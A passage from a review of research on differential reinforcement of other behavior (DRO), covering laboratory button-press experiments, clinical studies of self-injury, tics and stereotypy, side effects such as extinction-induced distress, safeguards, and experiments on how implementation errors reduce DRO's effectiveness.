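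In two experiments, DRO reduced target responding and increased other responding more than the comparison conditions did. But the increase in other responding usually didn't last, even though target responding stayed low.

Students' pressing of the target button did not recover when they stopped pressing the other button too. Rewards may have strengthened pressing the other button, leaving students less time for the target, but once they had that time back, something else must have been keeping target pressing low.

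The timing also counts against Skinner's feedback loop. A student who has stopped pressing the target button earns rewards as fast as the DRO schedule allows. If the student is still pressing the other button, more rewards than before will arrive just after a press. The loop should therefore have grown stronger at this stage, but students were pressing the other button less and less.

A learner who responds to contingency rather than contiguity would behave differently. As the target response declines, the contingency favoring the other response shrinks almost to nothing, as in the thumb-sucking example. Pressing the other button then earns hardly more than sitting still, so a student who wants to save effort will stop. This explanation predicts both the rise and the later decline of the other response, but the experiments did not test it against other explanations.

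Rey and colleagues concluded that DRO might accidentally reinforce other responses for a while, but that this could not fully explain why target responding decreased. They thought the decrease probably depended on how easily students could tell that the DRO rule was in effect.

Accidental reward did not keep up the one other response that the researchers counted, but it could have strengthened behavior they didn't measure. A student who had stopped pressing both buttons might have been drumming on the desk or holding the mouse very still when rewards arrived.

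### When rewards came free

Ingvarsson and Fernandez, who reviewed research on response-independent rewards, looked closely at individual students in the variable-time conditions of both Rey studies. These conditions come closest to a pure test of accidental reward.

In the long-duration study, three of nine students temporarily responded more on the other option when rewards were free, but the effect did not recur when they repeated the schedule. In the shorter study, four of the nine each had one session with a positive contingency strength for the other response, and this did not recur either.

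Ingvarsson and Fernandez also report an overall contingency strength of −0.55 for the other response under variable-time rewards in the long-duration study. This means that rewards tended to arrive when students were not making the other response. For example, the value would be −0.55 if a reward followed 5% of presses on the other button but came at 60% of comparable moments without a press. The schedule itself has no contingency in either direction, so a value this far from zero must reflect when students happened to respond or how the researchers calculated it.

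Accidental reward seldom seemed to have an effect in these sessions, but with a contingency strength of −0.55, rewards rarely followed the other response and so had little chance to strengthen it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a response that rewards often followed, such as screaming in a child who screams for much of the day.

The value of −0.55 comes from the comparison condition, where rewards were free, so it does not describe DRO either. The value for DRO must be calculated separately, because students distribute their responses differently under DRO and a reward depends on not making the target response. If the other response keeps a student away from the target, the DRO value should be positive, at least early on, even though the value under free rewards is negative.

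An older experiment suggests how often accidental reward affects people. Ono (1987) gave 20 students three levers and delivered rewards at fixed or varying intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds, whatever the students did. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior.

Catania and Cutts (1963) saw a much more common effect when one response did earn rewards. Presses on one button produced a reward about every 30 seconds on average, while presses on a second button never did, yet most people pressed both. A person who pressed the useless button, switched and then got a reward would have received it soon after the useless press. People stopped pressing the useless button when Catania and Cutts added a *changeover delay*, which prevents a press from earning a reward for a short time after a switch.

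This is some of the best evidence that contiguity can maintain a useless response in people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that changing the schedule might have affected behavior in other ways, so the delay doesn't prove that accidental rewards were responsible. The experiment also differs from DRO because people had to keep pressing one button to earn anything, and pressing a similar button nearby was an easy mistake. Under DRO, they could earn every reward by doing nothing.

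### Children and responses with a history

University students have had years of practice in working out how to respond to teachers and computer programs. In *“Other” behavior and the DRO*, Hangen, Romero and colleagues (2020) adapted Jessel, Borrero and Becraft's procedure and tried it with five children, some with intellectual and developmental disabilities and some with no known diagnosis.

The researchers measured the target response and two kinds of other response, one with a history of earning rewards and one without. The distinction matters outside the laboratory because a therapist might expect a boy to return to screaming if it used to bring his mother over, but not to start spitting if spitting had never got him anything.

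Other behavior increased in at least one DRO condition for every child, but as with the 13 students, a single increase was enough for a child to be counted as showing the effect. Hangen and colleagues concluded that DRO increases other behavior "at least initially", which fits the temporary rise in the long-duration student study.

During extinction, the target response and the previously rewarded response both fell to low rates for three of the five children. But responses with no reward history occurred more often during extinction than under DRO.

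Rewards cannot explain that last result, because extinction had removed them. Hangen and colleagues suggested that the increases under DRO might have the same cause as those in extinction. When a familiar response stops working, people and animals tend to vary what they do for a while, which psychologists call *extinction-induced variability*. DRO could produce it too, because the target behavior no longer earns its usual reward.

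The student experiments fit this suggestion less well. Jessel, Borrero and Becraft found that extinction raised other responding only slightly, and Rey and colleagues saw more of it under DRO than in extinction. Students may give up when they stop earning points, whereas young children may keep trying things. The children's task also allowed more than one kind of other response. With five children, it is hard to say which difference matters, but the results show that a rise in other behavior during DRO isn't by itself a sign that rewards are strengthening it.

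### Comparing the explanations

At least four explanations could account for a rise in other behavior under DRO. They imply different results when rewards stop, when rewards are given regardless of behavior, and when DRO continues for a long time.

| Cause of the rise | Extinction | Free rewards | Long exposure to DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental reward | No rise | A rise if rewards often follow the response | The rise lasts |
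| Variability from extinction | A rise at least as large as under DRO | A smaller rise, because target responses still get some rewards | The rise fades |
| Return of an old response | A rise in responses with a reward history | Little rise while target responses still seem to work | The rise fades |
| Working out the rule | Some trying out of other responses | Little change, because the old behavior still seems to work | The rise fades once the person has learned to wait |

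Accidental reward explains the results of long exposure least well, because the increase in other responding usually faded. It better explains why students showed more of this responding under DRO, where rewards could happen to follow it, than under extinction.

Extinction-induced variability explains why the rise is temporary, and it may also undermine the yoked control. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* examines comparisons between conditions that reward animals for varying their behavior and yoked conditions that allow variation but don't require it. According to the review, a yoked condition does not control properly for extinction-induced variability because no response goes consistently unrewarded. An animal in the yoked condition can keep repeating one response and still get occasional rewards.

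The same objection applies to the yoked students, who could still get rewards just after a target press. Extinction of the target is therefore more complete under DRO than under the yoked schedule, which could explain some of the additional responding on the other option. Separating the two causes requires testing extinction as well as free rewards, and Rey and colleagues included both.

Extinction is also an imperfect comparison. Without rewards, a student may lose interest in the whole task and press nothing. The rewards delivered under DRO might keep a student interested enough to try the other button. Other responding would then be higher under DRO than in extinction even if no reward had strengthened it.

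Resurgence, the return of an old response, can't explain much of what Jessel, Borrero and Becraft saw, because no rule in their experiment had ever given rewards for the other response. Resurgence was possible for the children, who had a previously rewarded response to return to. But that response fell to a low rate in extinction for three of the five children, and resurgence should be easy to see in extinction. A short burst of the response could still have come before the decline.

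Rewards continued under DRO and may have induced the response they had accompanied in the past. Extinction removes the rewards, so induction would explain why the response rose under DRO and fell under extinction. If induction is the cause, the response should also rise when rewards are given regardless of behavior, which researchers could test by adding that condition to the experiment with children.

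Many students may be working out the rule. O'Neill and colleagues told theirs to earn as many points as possible and warned them that the way to earn points might change. A student who hears this has good reason to try a second button when the first stops earning points. Those presses would look like a rise in other behavior, but they would end once the student discovered that waiting was enough.

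One of O'Neill's students behaved as if she had made that discovery. In her first phase of error-free DRO, she kept clicking at her earlier rate for three minutes, then dropped sharply in the last 30 seconds. In her second error-free phase, she stopped clicking. This experiment had no second button during DRO, so accidental reward for pressing another button could not have caused the decline. The gradual growth of some other habit is also hard to reconcile with a sudden drop, though one student's record is only an illustration. Ingvarsson and Fernandez make a similar argument about free rewards in clinics, where problem behavior often falls immediately, before accidental rewards could have built up a replacement.

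People can also infer the wrong rule. Aeschleman and colleagues (2003) asked participants to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did had any effect. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that people who saw the word only every six minutes, or never saw it, were the most confident that they had found a way to control it. Similarly, a student under DRO might decide that pressing the other button produces points because points have followed it once or twice. The student would then press it more because of a coincidence, as Skinner's theory predicts, but the increase would depend on a mistaken belief that further experience could correct.

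A changeover delay would help separate these possibilities. The experimenter could run DRO as usual, but hold back any reward due within a second or two after a press on the other button. Pressing on that button should then fall if it had depended on rewards that closely followed it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez recommend a similar test for free rewards, and argue that if a response persists even when it delays the reward, the reward probably induces it.

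Accidental reward and learning to wait could both contribute to the existing results. When the target response stops earning rewards, people have time to try other things, and DRO rewards may then help sustain one of these for a time. Learning to wait would explain why target responding stays low after the other response has faded, and there is little sign that accidental reward controls this later stage.

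### Harmless presses, short sessions

A two-button screen probably exaggerates how much DRO will increase any one response. If a student stops pressing one button, the only alternative the program records is pressing the other. A boy at home who stops hitting himself might pick up a toy, look out of the window, talk, scream or pinch his sister. Even if DRO made him twice as likely to try something new, screaming would account for only part of that increase.

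On the other hand, a program that records one or two responses can miss everything else. O'Neill and colleagues gave students a Slinky, a spinning top, pen and paper and other small items to occupy them during DRO. Any of these activities could have increased, but the researchers measured only clicks. They showed a single button during DRO because treatment normally tracks a single target, and they note that earlier experiments on mistakes in DRO did the same. No one seems to have directly replicated the Jessel, Rey or Hangen experiments since 2020, and studies with one button cannot replicate them.

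The sessions are also brief. O'Neill's DRO phases lasted three and a half minutes each, and some ended while a student's responding was still changing. A rise that would fade within the hour can look permanent in phases this short, and a habit that takes days to develop won't show up. The long-duration experiments reduce the first problem, but treatment for self-injury can go on for weeks or months.

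Pressing a useless button has no effect outside the task, but screaming may bring a parent, end a lesson or frighten another child into handing over a toy. If DRO temporarily increases screaming, these consequences could keep it going after that effect has ended. But screaming is more tiring than clicking, and the adults may respond in ways the boy dislikes. Button experiments leave out these influences, some of which could increase screaming and others reduce it, so the size of the rise in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size at home.

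The comparison is also limited because the students work out rules easily. Someone who can think "I get a point if I don't press" may abandon a useless response after a few minutes. A young child, or an adult with little language, might take longer to notice the rule and spend more time doing whatever happened to come before a reward. The five children in the Hangen experiment are too few to settle this.

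Laboratory experiments can also measure whether DRO leaves people doing anything useful. Iannaccone and Jessel (2021) gave students a task modeled on the stage of treatment when a therapist makes rewards less readily available. To get the rewards back after a delay, students had to do something appropriate to the situation while they waited under the DRA version, but only had to avoid a response that stood in for problem behavior under the DRO version.

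Iannaccone and Jessel found that the response that stood in for problem behavior stayed low under both the DRO and the differential reinforcement of alternative behavior (DRA) requirements, but appropriate behavior was more common under DRA. In treatment, DRO could get a boy through a long wait without hitting himself, but he would be less likely to play or do schoolwork during the wait than if his rewards depended on doing so.

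## Clinical studies of DRO and its side effects

Clinical studies of DRO examine scratching, rocking and self-injury instead of button presses, often in people with little or no speech, and some follow a person for months. Their main weakness is that researchers usually count only the target response. In the mid-1990s, Miller found that very few studies reported what happened to other behavior, so the evidence on whether treated people acquire new problems comes from those few.

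### Comparing a person with himself

Most of these studies have a handful of participants and no control group. Researchers compare each person's behavior with and without treatment, often in a *reversal design*. They count the target response during a baseline, then start the treatment, stop it, and start it again. Suppose the boy who hits his head does so 60 times in a half-hour session at baseline, 10 times under DRO, 60 times when DRO stops, and 10 times when it resumes. A new medicine could explain one drop, but it could explain both only if its effects started and stopped when DRO did.

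A design that tests a treatment by withdrawing it works only if the effect disappears when the treatment stops. DRO usually meets this condition. Miller reports that the target response often returns to its baseline level immediately. Researchers who don't want to withdraw a treatment can start it at different times for different people (a *multiple-baseline design*) or switch between two treatments from session to session (an *alternating-treatments design*).

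With any of these designs, researchers can detect a side effect only if they count the other behavior from the first baseline onward. Some side effects may also persist after DRO ends. If DRO makes the boy scream more and his mother starts coming when he screams, her attention could keep him screaming. A researcher who expected the screaming to decrease once DRO ended might then wrongly conclude that DRO had played no part in it.

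### Distress over a lost reward

Researchers use "side effect" for several kinds of events. A child may cry or lash out because he has just lost a reward. Another problem behavior he already had may become more common as the target behavior declines. Or a reward may strengthen something new that he was doing when he received it, which is the danger described in textbook warnings.

Cowdery, Iwata and Pace (1990), whose study Miller describes, treated a nine-year-old boy who scratched himself. He earned a penny for each interval without scratching and later exchanged his pennies for treats. The interval grew from two minutes to thirty, and the treatment greatly reduced his scratching. But the first time he scratched himself and heard that he would not get a penny, he began to cry. After that, he tended to cry or shout whenever he scratched himself during an interval.

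The pennies probably did not reinforce the crying. He cried just after scratching himself, when he had to go at least two more minutes without scratching to earn the next penny. He seems to have been upset at losing one.

Miller saw something similar in Perry, who could earn stars for going without disruptive behavior. Perry became aggressive when the adults told him that an interval had ended and he had not earned a star. They stopped telling him, and the aggression quickly went away. He could still miss stars after that, so the announcement seems to have provoked him more than missing the star did. No one else in the thesis reacted this way, and Perry's was the only experiment in it where participants were told when they had missed a reward.

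Timothy Vollmer and colleagues (1993) thought that extinction had caused the crying in Cowdery's study. They compared DRO with attention given on a schedule that did not depend on behavior. According to Miller, aggression and disruption were higher under DRO, but this disappeared before the end of treatment.

Both treatments provided attention that could have arrived just after an aggressive act, so accidental reward alone does not explain why DRO produced more aggression. Under DRO, people also lost attention when they did not meet the requirement, which could have made them angry. The aggression faded, which fits this explanation because people lose fewer rewards as the target behavior declines. But the fading doesn't rule out reinforcement, since any push from DRO toward behavior that displaces the target would have faded too.

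### Withholding attention

Whether DRO needs to strengthen other behavior depends on what makes the target behavior decline. Mazaleski, Iwata and colleagues (1993) examined this in *Analysis of the Reinforcement and Extinction Components in DRO Contingencies with Self-Injury*, a study of three women with developmental disabilities. They first did a *functional analysis*, a test of which consequences maintain a behavior, and found that attention maintained all three women's self-injury. They also identified items that each woman liked and items that she did not, to use as DRO rewards.

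When the researchers rewarded three women for not injuring themselves but did not withhold attention when they did, two of them kept injuring themselves at high rates. All three had low rates when the researchers added extinction to DRO, and also when they used extinction alone.

For two of these women, rewarding the absence of self-injury was not enough to strengthen any behavior that could replace it. Extinction alone was enough to reduce self-injury, and it involved no rewards that could have strengthened other behavior. Mazaleski and colleagues concluded that extinction may be critical to DRO. According to Miller, they and Vollmer's team thought the rewards mainly made up for the attention people lost. On that view, a therapist could avoid giving rewards at bad moments by using extinction alone, but people who already get little attention would then get even less.

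Extinction is not always possible, because some behavior produces its own reward, such as a pleasant sensation or relief from an itch. *Reducing Covert Self-Injurious Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* (2012) describes a treatment for skin picking that happened only when the person was alone. Variable momentary DRO, in which an adult checks at irregular times, reduced the picking without extinction or added punishment. Something other than extinction must have caused the reduction, perhaps the loss of rewards or the strengthening of other behavior.

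In *DRO Contingencies*, Lindberg, Iwata and colleagues (1999) tested the same momentary rule with three people who injured themselves for social rewards such as attention. For two of them, the researchers compared fixed and variable whole-interval schedules, then compared the variable schedule with the momentary one. All three schedules reduced self-injury. The third person received only the momentary schedule, in a reversal design, and it also reduced self-injury.

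Lindberg and colleagues recommended momentary schedules because the adult doesn't have to watch constantly and the person may earn more rewards. More rewards reduce deprivation and probably mean the person gets upset over lost ones less often, but they also create more occasions when a reward could follow a scream.

Sometimes the reward in DRO increases the target response. In *A preliminary procedure for predicting the positive and negative effects*, Piazza, Fisher and colleagues offered various items to two people with severe self-injury and recorded how much each person liked each item and how often they injured themselves when it was available. The researchers then used some of the items as rewards in DRO. Well-liked items that had been associated with high rates of self-injury increased it, even though DRO never rewarded self-injury. This looks like the induction that Ingvarsson and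 Fernandez described, in which a reward prompts behavior instead of strengthening what came before it. Well-liked items that had been associated with less self-injury did not change it under DRO, although the researchers had shown that these items could reinforce other behavior.

### Problems that nobody treated

Some of the most direct evidence on other problem behavior comes from Miller, who recorded it in several experiments. The first involved Matthew and Peter, two men in their twenties with severe learning disabilities and no speech. Matthew swayed his head and made a continual low moan. Peter rocked his body and stared at his hand. Miller treated the head-swaying and the rocking but not the moaning or the hand-staring.

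Each man had 16 five-minute sessions of each kind of DRO. Matthew earned chocolate and ten seconds of music, and Peter earned pieces of orange. An observer checked for each behavior every ten seconds. The table shows the average percentage of checks at which each behavior was occurring.

| Behavior | Baseline | Whole-interval DRO | Momentary DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew's head-swaying (target) | 45% | 58% | 34% |
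| Matthew's moaning (untreated) | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| Peter's rocking (target) | 39% | 17% | 15% |
| Peter's hand-gazing (untreated) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

Matthew tended to sway and moan at the same time, and the two behaviors rose and fell together. Whole-interval DRO did not help with either. He earned no rewards in half of those sessions, so the procedure often came close to simply withholding rewards. His moaning rose slightly, but he earned too few rewards for them to have had much to do with it.

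Peter tended to stop rocking in order to look at his hand, which made hand-gazing a likely replacement. Hand-gazing began to increase late in the whole-interval DRO phase, once he had stopped rocking altogether, but its average for the whole phase was below baseline.

Miller also changed DRO in a way that limits what these results can show. In both versions, the adults withheld the reward if any undesirable behavior was occurring when the reward was due, or had occurred just before. Peter's baseline figures show how much difference this could make, assuming that he never rocked and gazed at his hand at the same time, and that an adult using momentary DRO checked at moments he could not predict.

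| | Only rocking cancels the reward | Hand-gazing cancels it too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward if hand-gazing | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of reward if not hand-gazing | 48% | 48% |
| Contingency strength for hand-gazing | +0.52 | −0.48 |

The 48% is the 36% of the time when Peter was doing neither, divided by the 75% when he was not looking at his hand. Ordinary DRO would have strongly favored hand-gazing at the start of treatment, whereas Miller's version discouraged it almost as strongly. The small change in Peter's hand-gazing is therefore reassuring about DRO with this precaution, but is weak evidence about DRO without it.

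In a second experiment, a man named Paddy rocked, bit his hand and hit his face. Miller treated only the rocking, but the self-injury fell even more. Across the experiments, momentary DRO reduced untreated problem behavior in five people and whole-interval DRO reduced it in two, possibly because the behaviors often occurred together. Miller also suggests that the rewards supplied some of the stimulation that people had been getting from their problem behavior, so they needed less of it.

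Mark, who took part in the same experiment as Perry, was a clearer exception. He showed more of an untreated problem behavior under both kinds of DRO. Accidental reward is an unlikely cause, since the adults withheld rewards around undesirable behavior. Psychologists call a change in one behavior that comes from changing another *response covariation*. Someone who stops rocking has time and energy for other things, and may already have another habit that provides a similar sensation.

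Derwas and Jones (1993) also measured untreated behavior, which Miller reports increased for some of their participants as the target behavior declined. That pattern fits response covariation, but rewards could also have helped strengthen the untreated behavior. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when each reward was given and whether the untreated behavior fell once they stopped giving rewards just after it.

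The clearest case of a reward strengthening whatever it followed comes from an experiment rather than a treatment. Zeiler (1970) gave six children sweets for not pressing a key. Two of them began to do more of what they had been doing when a sweet arrived, which for one boy was searching the floor for a dropped sweet. Miller points out that the same thing happens under other reward schedules, so it may not be specific to DRO.

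Lost rewards or extinction best explain the crying and aggression in these clinical studies, and response covariation best explains the increases in untreated behavior. None of the cases clearly shows a DRO reward creating a new problem. Miller found informal reports that this seldom happens, but therapists concentrating on the target behavior may have missed new problems.

### How well DRO works

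The risk of side effects also has to be weighed against how much DRO helps. Most published studies report that it reduced the target response, but some found no improvement, and in a few the response increased. Miller cautions that nobody knows how many unsuccessful studies went unpublished.

Poor design explains some of the failures. In one study that Miller cites, a person injured himself about six times a minute, yet the DRO interval was five minutes. If the responses came at random, his chance of getting through an interval without any, and so earning a reward, would be $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion.

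Mohamed, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of differential reinforcement of other behaviors therapy for tic disorder*, combined eight studies, with 79 children in total, of tics, which are sudden, repetitive movements or sounds. All eight offered the children money for suppressing their tics, and most used five-minute sessions. The average number of tics per minute fell in every study, including from 4.4 to 2.7 in the largest, which had 21 children.

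The combined result is harder to interpret. Mohamed and colleagues report a standardized mean difference of −10.25, which would mean that tics fell by about ten standard deviations. Their own figures don't support an effect that large. Tics fell by little more than half a standard deviation in the largest study, and by between five and six even in the study with the biggest drop, which had just three children. The −10.25 may be a difference of about ten tics per minute instead.

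None of the eight studies had a control group, so the improvement could partly reflect practice or children trying harder because they knew adults were counting their tics. Mohamed and colleagues worried that DRO might reward a child for suppressing tics while spitting or screaming, and called for research on this. Their analysis combined only tic counts, so it cannot show whether this happened.

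Hedquist and Roscoe (2020) compared DRO with DRA, which rewards one specified replacement behavior, in three children with autism who showed stereotypy. They alternated the treatments and did not physically block the stereotypy in either. DRA produced larger and more consistent reductions, according to the practitioners' guide *Differential Reinforcement*.

The children's stereotypy seemed to provide its own reward, so adults could not use extinction by withholding attention. That may have put DRO at a disadvantage. DRA reinforced a particular activity that could occupy the children, while under DRO they had to find something else to do. The comparison included only three children, so it does not show that DRA is always better. The same guide describes an adult with autism whose long-standing stereotypy fell quickly, both at work and during leisure, under momentary DRO combined with a small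 penalty.

Improvements under DRO often do not last. Miller describes one exception, a smoker who had still not resumed smoking thirty months after treatment, apparently because friends' approval and better health had replaced the rewards. Without such benefits, a person who has learned only that stopping a behavior earns food has little reason not to resume it when the food ends.

### Rewarding an accurate record

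Adults can also reward a child for noticing and reporting whether a behavior occurred, even when it did. *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring* (2026) compared this with DRO in three boys with autism: Jack (14), Alex (14) and Jim (6). Alex and Jim recited lines from television shows, Jim also bit his fingers, and Jack sang in a high voice and rocked in his chair. Each boy first learned to mark whether an adult's behavior had occurred in a 30-second interval, then learned to do the same for his own behavior.

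Under DRO, a boy was rewarded only for intervals without stereotypy. Under the accuracy rule, he earned food and praise whenever his mark matched the researcher's, even if he had been reciting throughout. In a third condition, each rule applied to half the intervals. The boys did not know which rule applied, and they got all their food at the end of the five-minute session.

Alex did what each rule rewarded. While he was learning to record himself, his marks were always accurate, but he recited in at least 90% of intervals. DRO eventually reduced the reciting to zero. When the researchers resumed rewarding accuracy, his marks remained accurate and the reciting returned to 90–100% of intervals.

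In the mixed condition, Alex recited in every interval of the first session but in none by the end, and his marks were all accurate. The researchers then returned to the accuracy rule, and the reciting increased again. A second round of the mixed condition brought it back to zero.

The possible earnings in a ten-interval session explain why this might have happened.

| What Alex does | DRO | Accuracy rule | Mixed condition |
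|---|---|---|---|
| Recites throughout, records accurately | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Does not recite, records accurately | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Staying quiet doubled what Alex earned in the mixed condition but gained him nothing under the accuracy rule. Food arrived only at the end of these sessions, so it could not have closely followed most of his quiet intervals. That makes it hard to attribute the decline to rewards strengthening whatever he was doing during those intervals, although he had earlier experienced DRO with food after each interval.

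The other two boys' stereotypy unexpectedly fell during training, when the researchers were rewarding only accuracy, and it stayed low. Jack correctly marked none of the intervals in which it occurred, and Jim correctly marked one in eight. Both were right about nearly all the intervals in which it did not occur.

The researchers required a score of 90% before ending the accuracy condition. A boy whose stereotypy occurs in one interval out of ten can reach that score by marking every interval as free of it. The researchers suggested that Jack and Jim might have kept stereotypy low because they could then earn almost every reward with the same mark. If so, the reward for accuracy reduced the behavior without teaching either boy to report it when it occurred.

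The researchers chose boys whose stereotypy was not dangerous because they worried that the accuracy rule might accidentally reinforce it. Jack's and Jim's stereotypy stayed low under that rule. Alex recited in nearly every interval, but he had done so before, so there was almost no room for an increase. The study did not track other problem behavior, so it offers no direct evidence on whether DRO made any of it more common. The boys' mothers were neutral about whether stereotypy had decreased at home.

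### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to withhold the reward for other problem behavior too. Repp and Deitz (1979), whose advice Miller recounts, suggested giving staff a list of every undesirable behavior a person might show, so that no reward would coincide with any of them. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes a version used in an Italian prison. Prisoners earned one token a day, a smiley-face sticker, if they had not destroyed property, attacked anyone or injured themselves, so they could not earn it by replacing one of these behaviors with another.

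Each behavior added to the list makes the reward harder to earn. If the boy who hits himself twice a minute also spits once a minute, independently of the hitting, and spitting resets the timer, his chance of getting through 30 seconds falls from 37% to 22%. The average wait for a reward rises from 52 seconds to 70. The therapist could shorten the interval, or do as Miller did and withhold a reward only when the other behavior occurs around the time the reward is due. Miller's rule makes the reward easier to earn, but the boy could then spit early in the interval without delaying it.

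A list also covers only behavior that someone has thought of. Miller therefore recommends recording untreated behavior, both good and bad. The recording has to begin before treatment. Peter's habit of interrupting his rocking to look at his hand is the kind of behavior to look for. The observer should also note when the person receives or misses a reward. Screaming that follows missed rewards needs a different remedy from screaming that rewards have strengthened. For Perry, it was enough to stop announcing the missed stars.

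The other main safeguard is to specify something for the person to do. The teaching page *Differential Reinforcement* recommends DRA for children because it reinforces a useful skill while reducing the problem behavior. Adults have to teach and prompt the skill, since a child is unlikely to discover it alone. Miller suggests starting with DRO and then training a replacement that serves the same purpose as the target behavior. If the boy hits himself for attention, the adult could use DRO until he does it less, then teach him to tap her arm instead and give him attention whenever he does. If she responds reliably, he can keep using the tap to get her attention after the DRO timer is gone.

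## Experiments that build errors into DRO

An adult running DRO has to notice every instance of the target response, and she will sometimes fail. If the boy hits himself and she rushes to comfort him, as she did before treatment, she has given a reinforcer that the rules forbid, which behavior analysts call a *commission error*. If he goes thirty seconds without hitting himself but she is answering the door and doesn't reward him, she has made an *omission error*, a failure to give a reinforcer that he has earned.

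She would also make a commission error if she missed a hit, let the timer run and rewarded him at the end of the interval. This is an easy mistake because a glance can show her that he has hit himself, but she has to watch for the full thirty seconds to know that he hasn't. If she looks away for ten of them, and he hits himself at random twice a minute on average, there is a 28% chance that she will miss a hit.

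In *Effects of environmental distractions on teachers' procedural integrity with three function-based treatments*, Berdeaux and colleagues (2022) had five teachers carry out a form of DRO, a form of DRA and a response-independent schedule in a laboratory version of a classroom, with escape from something unpleasant as the reinforcer in each. The teachers followed all three procedures about equally well without distractions, but all five made more mistakes when students distracted them. Distraction generally affected DRA most, particularly the delivery of rewards. Under DRO, the teachers tended to make more mistakes in responding to problem behavior.

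A supervisor may not catch these mistakes. In *Frequency of Implementation Errors Negatively Affects Accuracy of Fidelity Data*, Aguilar, Cooper and St. Peter (2023) asked novice observers to score videos of a procedure based on DRO, and the novices were less accurate when the errors were more frequent. Training probably helps. In *Impacts of Error Rate and Therapist Appearance on the Accuracy of Fidelity Data Collection*, Aguilar (2023) tested nine certified behavior analysts, who were generally accurate even when the therapist in the video followed the procedure only 40% of the time.

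O'Neill and colleagues know of no study that describes which errors people commonly make when they run DRO in practice. Researchers have instead programmed computers to make errors at chosen rates, to find out how many errors can occur before DRO stops working.

### Clicking at five levels of fidelity

*Procedural fidelity* is the degree to which someone carries out a procedure as designed. O'Neill and colleagues varied it in the clicking task described earlier and analyzed data from 11 adults aged 19 to 38. Participants clicked a black button that vanished for about a third of a second after each click and reappeared elsewhere on the screen. Clicking earned points for a minute and a half. The program then switched, without a signal, to a two-second resetting DRO for three and a half minutes. Each participant was scheduled to complete this sequence ten times, twice at each of five levels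 of fidelity.

At 100% fidelity, the program followed the DRO rule exactly. At lower levels, it made both kinds of error. At 60% fidelity, for example, each click had a 40% chance of earning a point, and each two-second interval without a click had a 60% chance. Every click restarted the timer, including those that earned points.

The researchers counted DRO as effective in a phase if the average rate of clicking was at least 80% lower than in the preceding baseline. The totals differ because a software fault left two participants without some of their later phases.

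| Fidelity | Chance that a click earned a point | Chance that a clean interval earned a point | Phases in which DRO was effective | Median change in clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 14 of 22 | −93.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 17 of 22 | −91.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 13 of 21 | −94% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 7 of 20 | −54.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 2 of 22 | −5.5% |

DRO worked about as well at 60% fidelity as it did without errors. It was much less reliable at 40% and had almost no effect at 20%. The difference from error-free DRO was statistically significant only at 20%, though it came close at 40%. The tests found no difference at 60% or 80%, but with 11 people they could easily have missed a modest one.

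Results varied widely among participants. Four clicked little in almost every phase, and three of these had stopped completely by the end of every phase except one at 20% fidelity. Another four clicked less at 60% fidelity and above, but not at 40% or 20%. For the remaining three, DRO reduced clicking only at 80% and 100% fidelity, and by the end of the lower-fidelity phases they were clicking at least as fast as in baseline.

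### Why error-free DRO did not come out best

DRO was effective in more phases at 80% fidelity than at 100%, partly because the error-free phase always came first in each session, when participants were still learning that waiting earned points. By the time they reached a phase with errors, they had already had some practice at waiting.

The researchers also averaged clicking over the whole phase, including the time before a participant noticed the change. Someone who clicked at the baseline rate would have had to stop completely within 42 seconds to reach the 80% criterion. The woman who kept clicking for three minutes of her first error-free phase could have shown a drop of at most about 14%, even if she did not click in the last 30 seconds.

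The design also favored error-free DRO. The researchers excluded two of their original 13 participants because their clicking had not fallen by the end of the first error-free phase. The results therefore describe only people for whom DRO had already worked once, and don't show how errors affect people who are slow to respond to it.

O'Neill and colleagues describe their findings as tentative, partly because the phases were short. One participant stopped clicking for over a minute in each of her 80% phases, then began again near the end. If those phases had been a minute shorter, they would have looked like complete successes. The researchers suggest that they may have measured people's first reactions to a new rule rather than their behavior after longer exposure.

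The effects also did not always repeat. A participant's two phases at the same level of fidelity led to the same conclusion in 45 of 52 comparisons, but for six people, the two phases led to different conclusions at one or two levels. Many of the reversals in this experiment are convincing, but the exact point at which DRO stops working is uncertain.

### What clicking and waiting were worth

The points available help explain why DRO became so much less effective between 60% and 40% fidelity. A participant who clicks once a second never leaves a two-second gap, so she earns points only through commission errors. A participant who doesn't click at all earns points only for intervals without a click, and misses some of them because of omission errors.

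| Fidelity | Points per minute for waiting | Points per minute for one click a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 24 | 12 |
| 60% | 18 | 24 |
| 40% | 12 | 36 |
| 20% | 6 | 48 |

More generally, if $f$ is the fidelity as a fraction and $c$ is the number of clicks per minute, waiting earns $30f$ points a minute and steady clicking earns $(1-f)c$, as long as the gaps between clicks stay under two seconds. Clicking then pays better than waiting when

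$$c > \frac{30f}{1-f}.$$

At 80% fidelity, a participant would need to click more than 120 times a minute to earn more points than by waiting, which is hard when the button keeps vanishing and moving. At 60%, she would need only 45 clicks a minute. At 40% or 20%, any steady rate with gaps under two seconds would earn more than waiting. At those levels the errors had reversed the incentive, so a participant trying to earn as many points as possible should have clicked.

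Some people kept waiting anyway, possibly because they did not discover that clicking was now rewarded. One woman clicked just once in her first 40% phase, and that click happened to earn nothing. A man, by contrast, never went two seconds without clicking in his second 40% phase, so he could not find out what waiting would earn.

In both cases, what the participants had already learned determined which errors they encountered. A commission error can happen only after a click, so someone who has stopped clicking won't encounter one. Even someone who tries a few clicks may not notice the errors. Three clicks in a row have a 51% chance of earning nothing at 80% fidelity and a 22% chance at 60%.

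### One kind of error at a time

Two earlier sets of experiments examined commission and omission errors separately. O'Neill and colleagues describe a study in which Foreman and colleagues (2023) tested only commission errors, with six university students and a three-second DRO. The program alternated every minute between error-free DRO and DRO with errors. For three students, DRO kept clicking low even at 20% fidelity, when 80% of clicks earned a point. For the other three, it stopped working at 60% fidelity or below.

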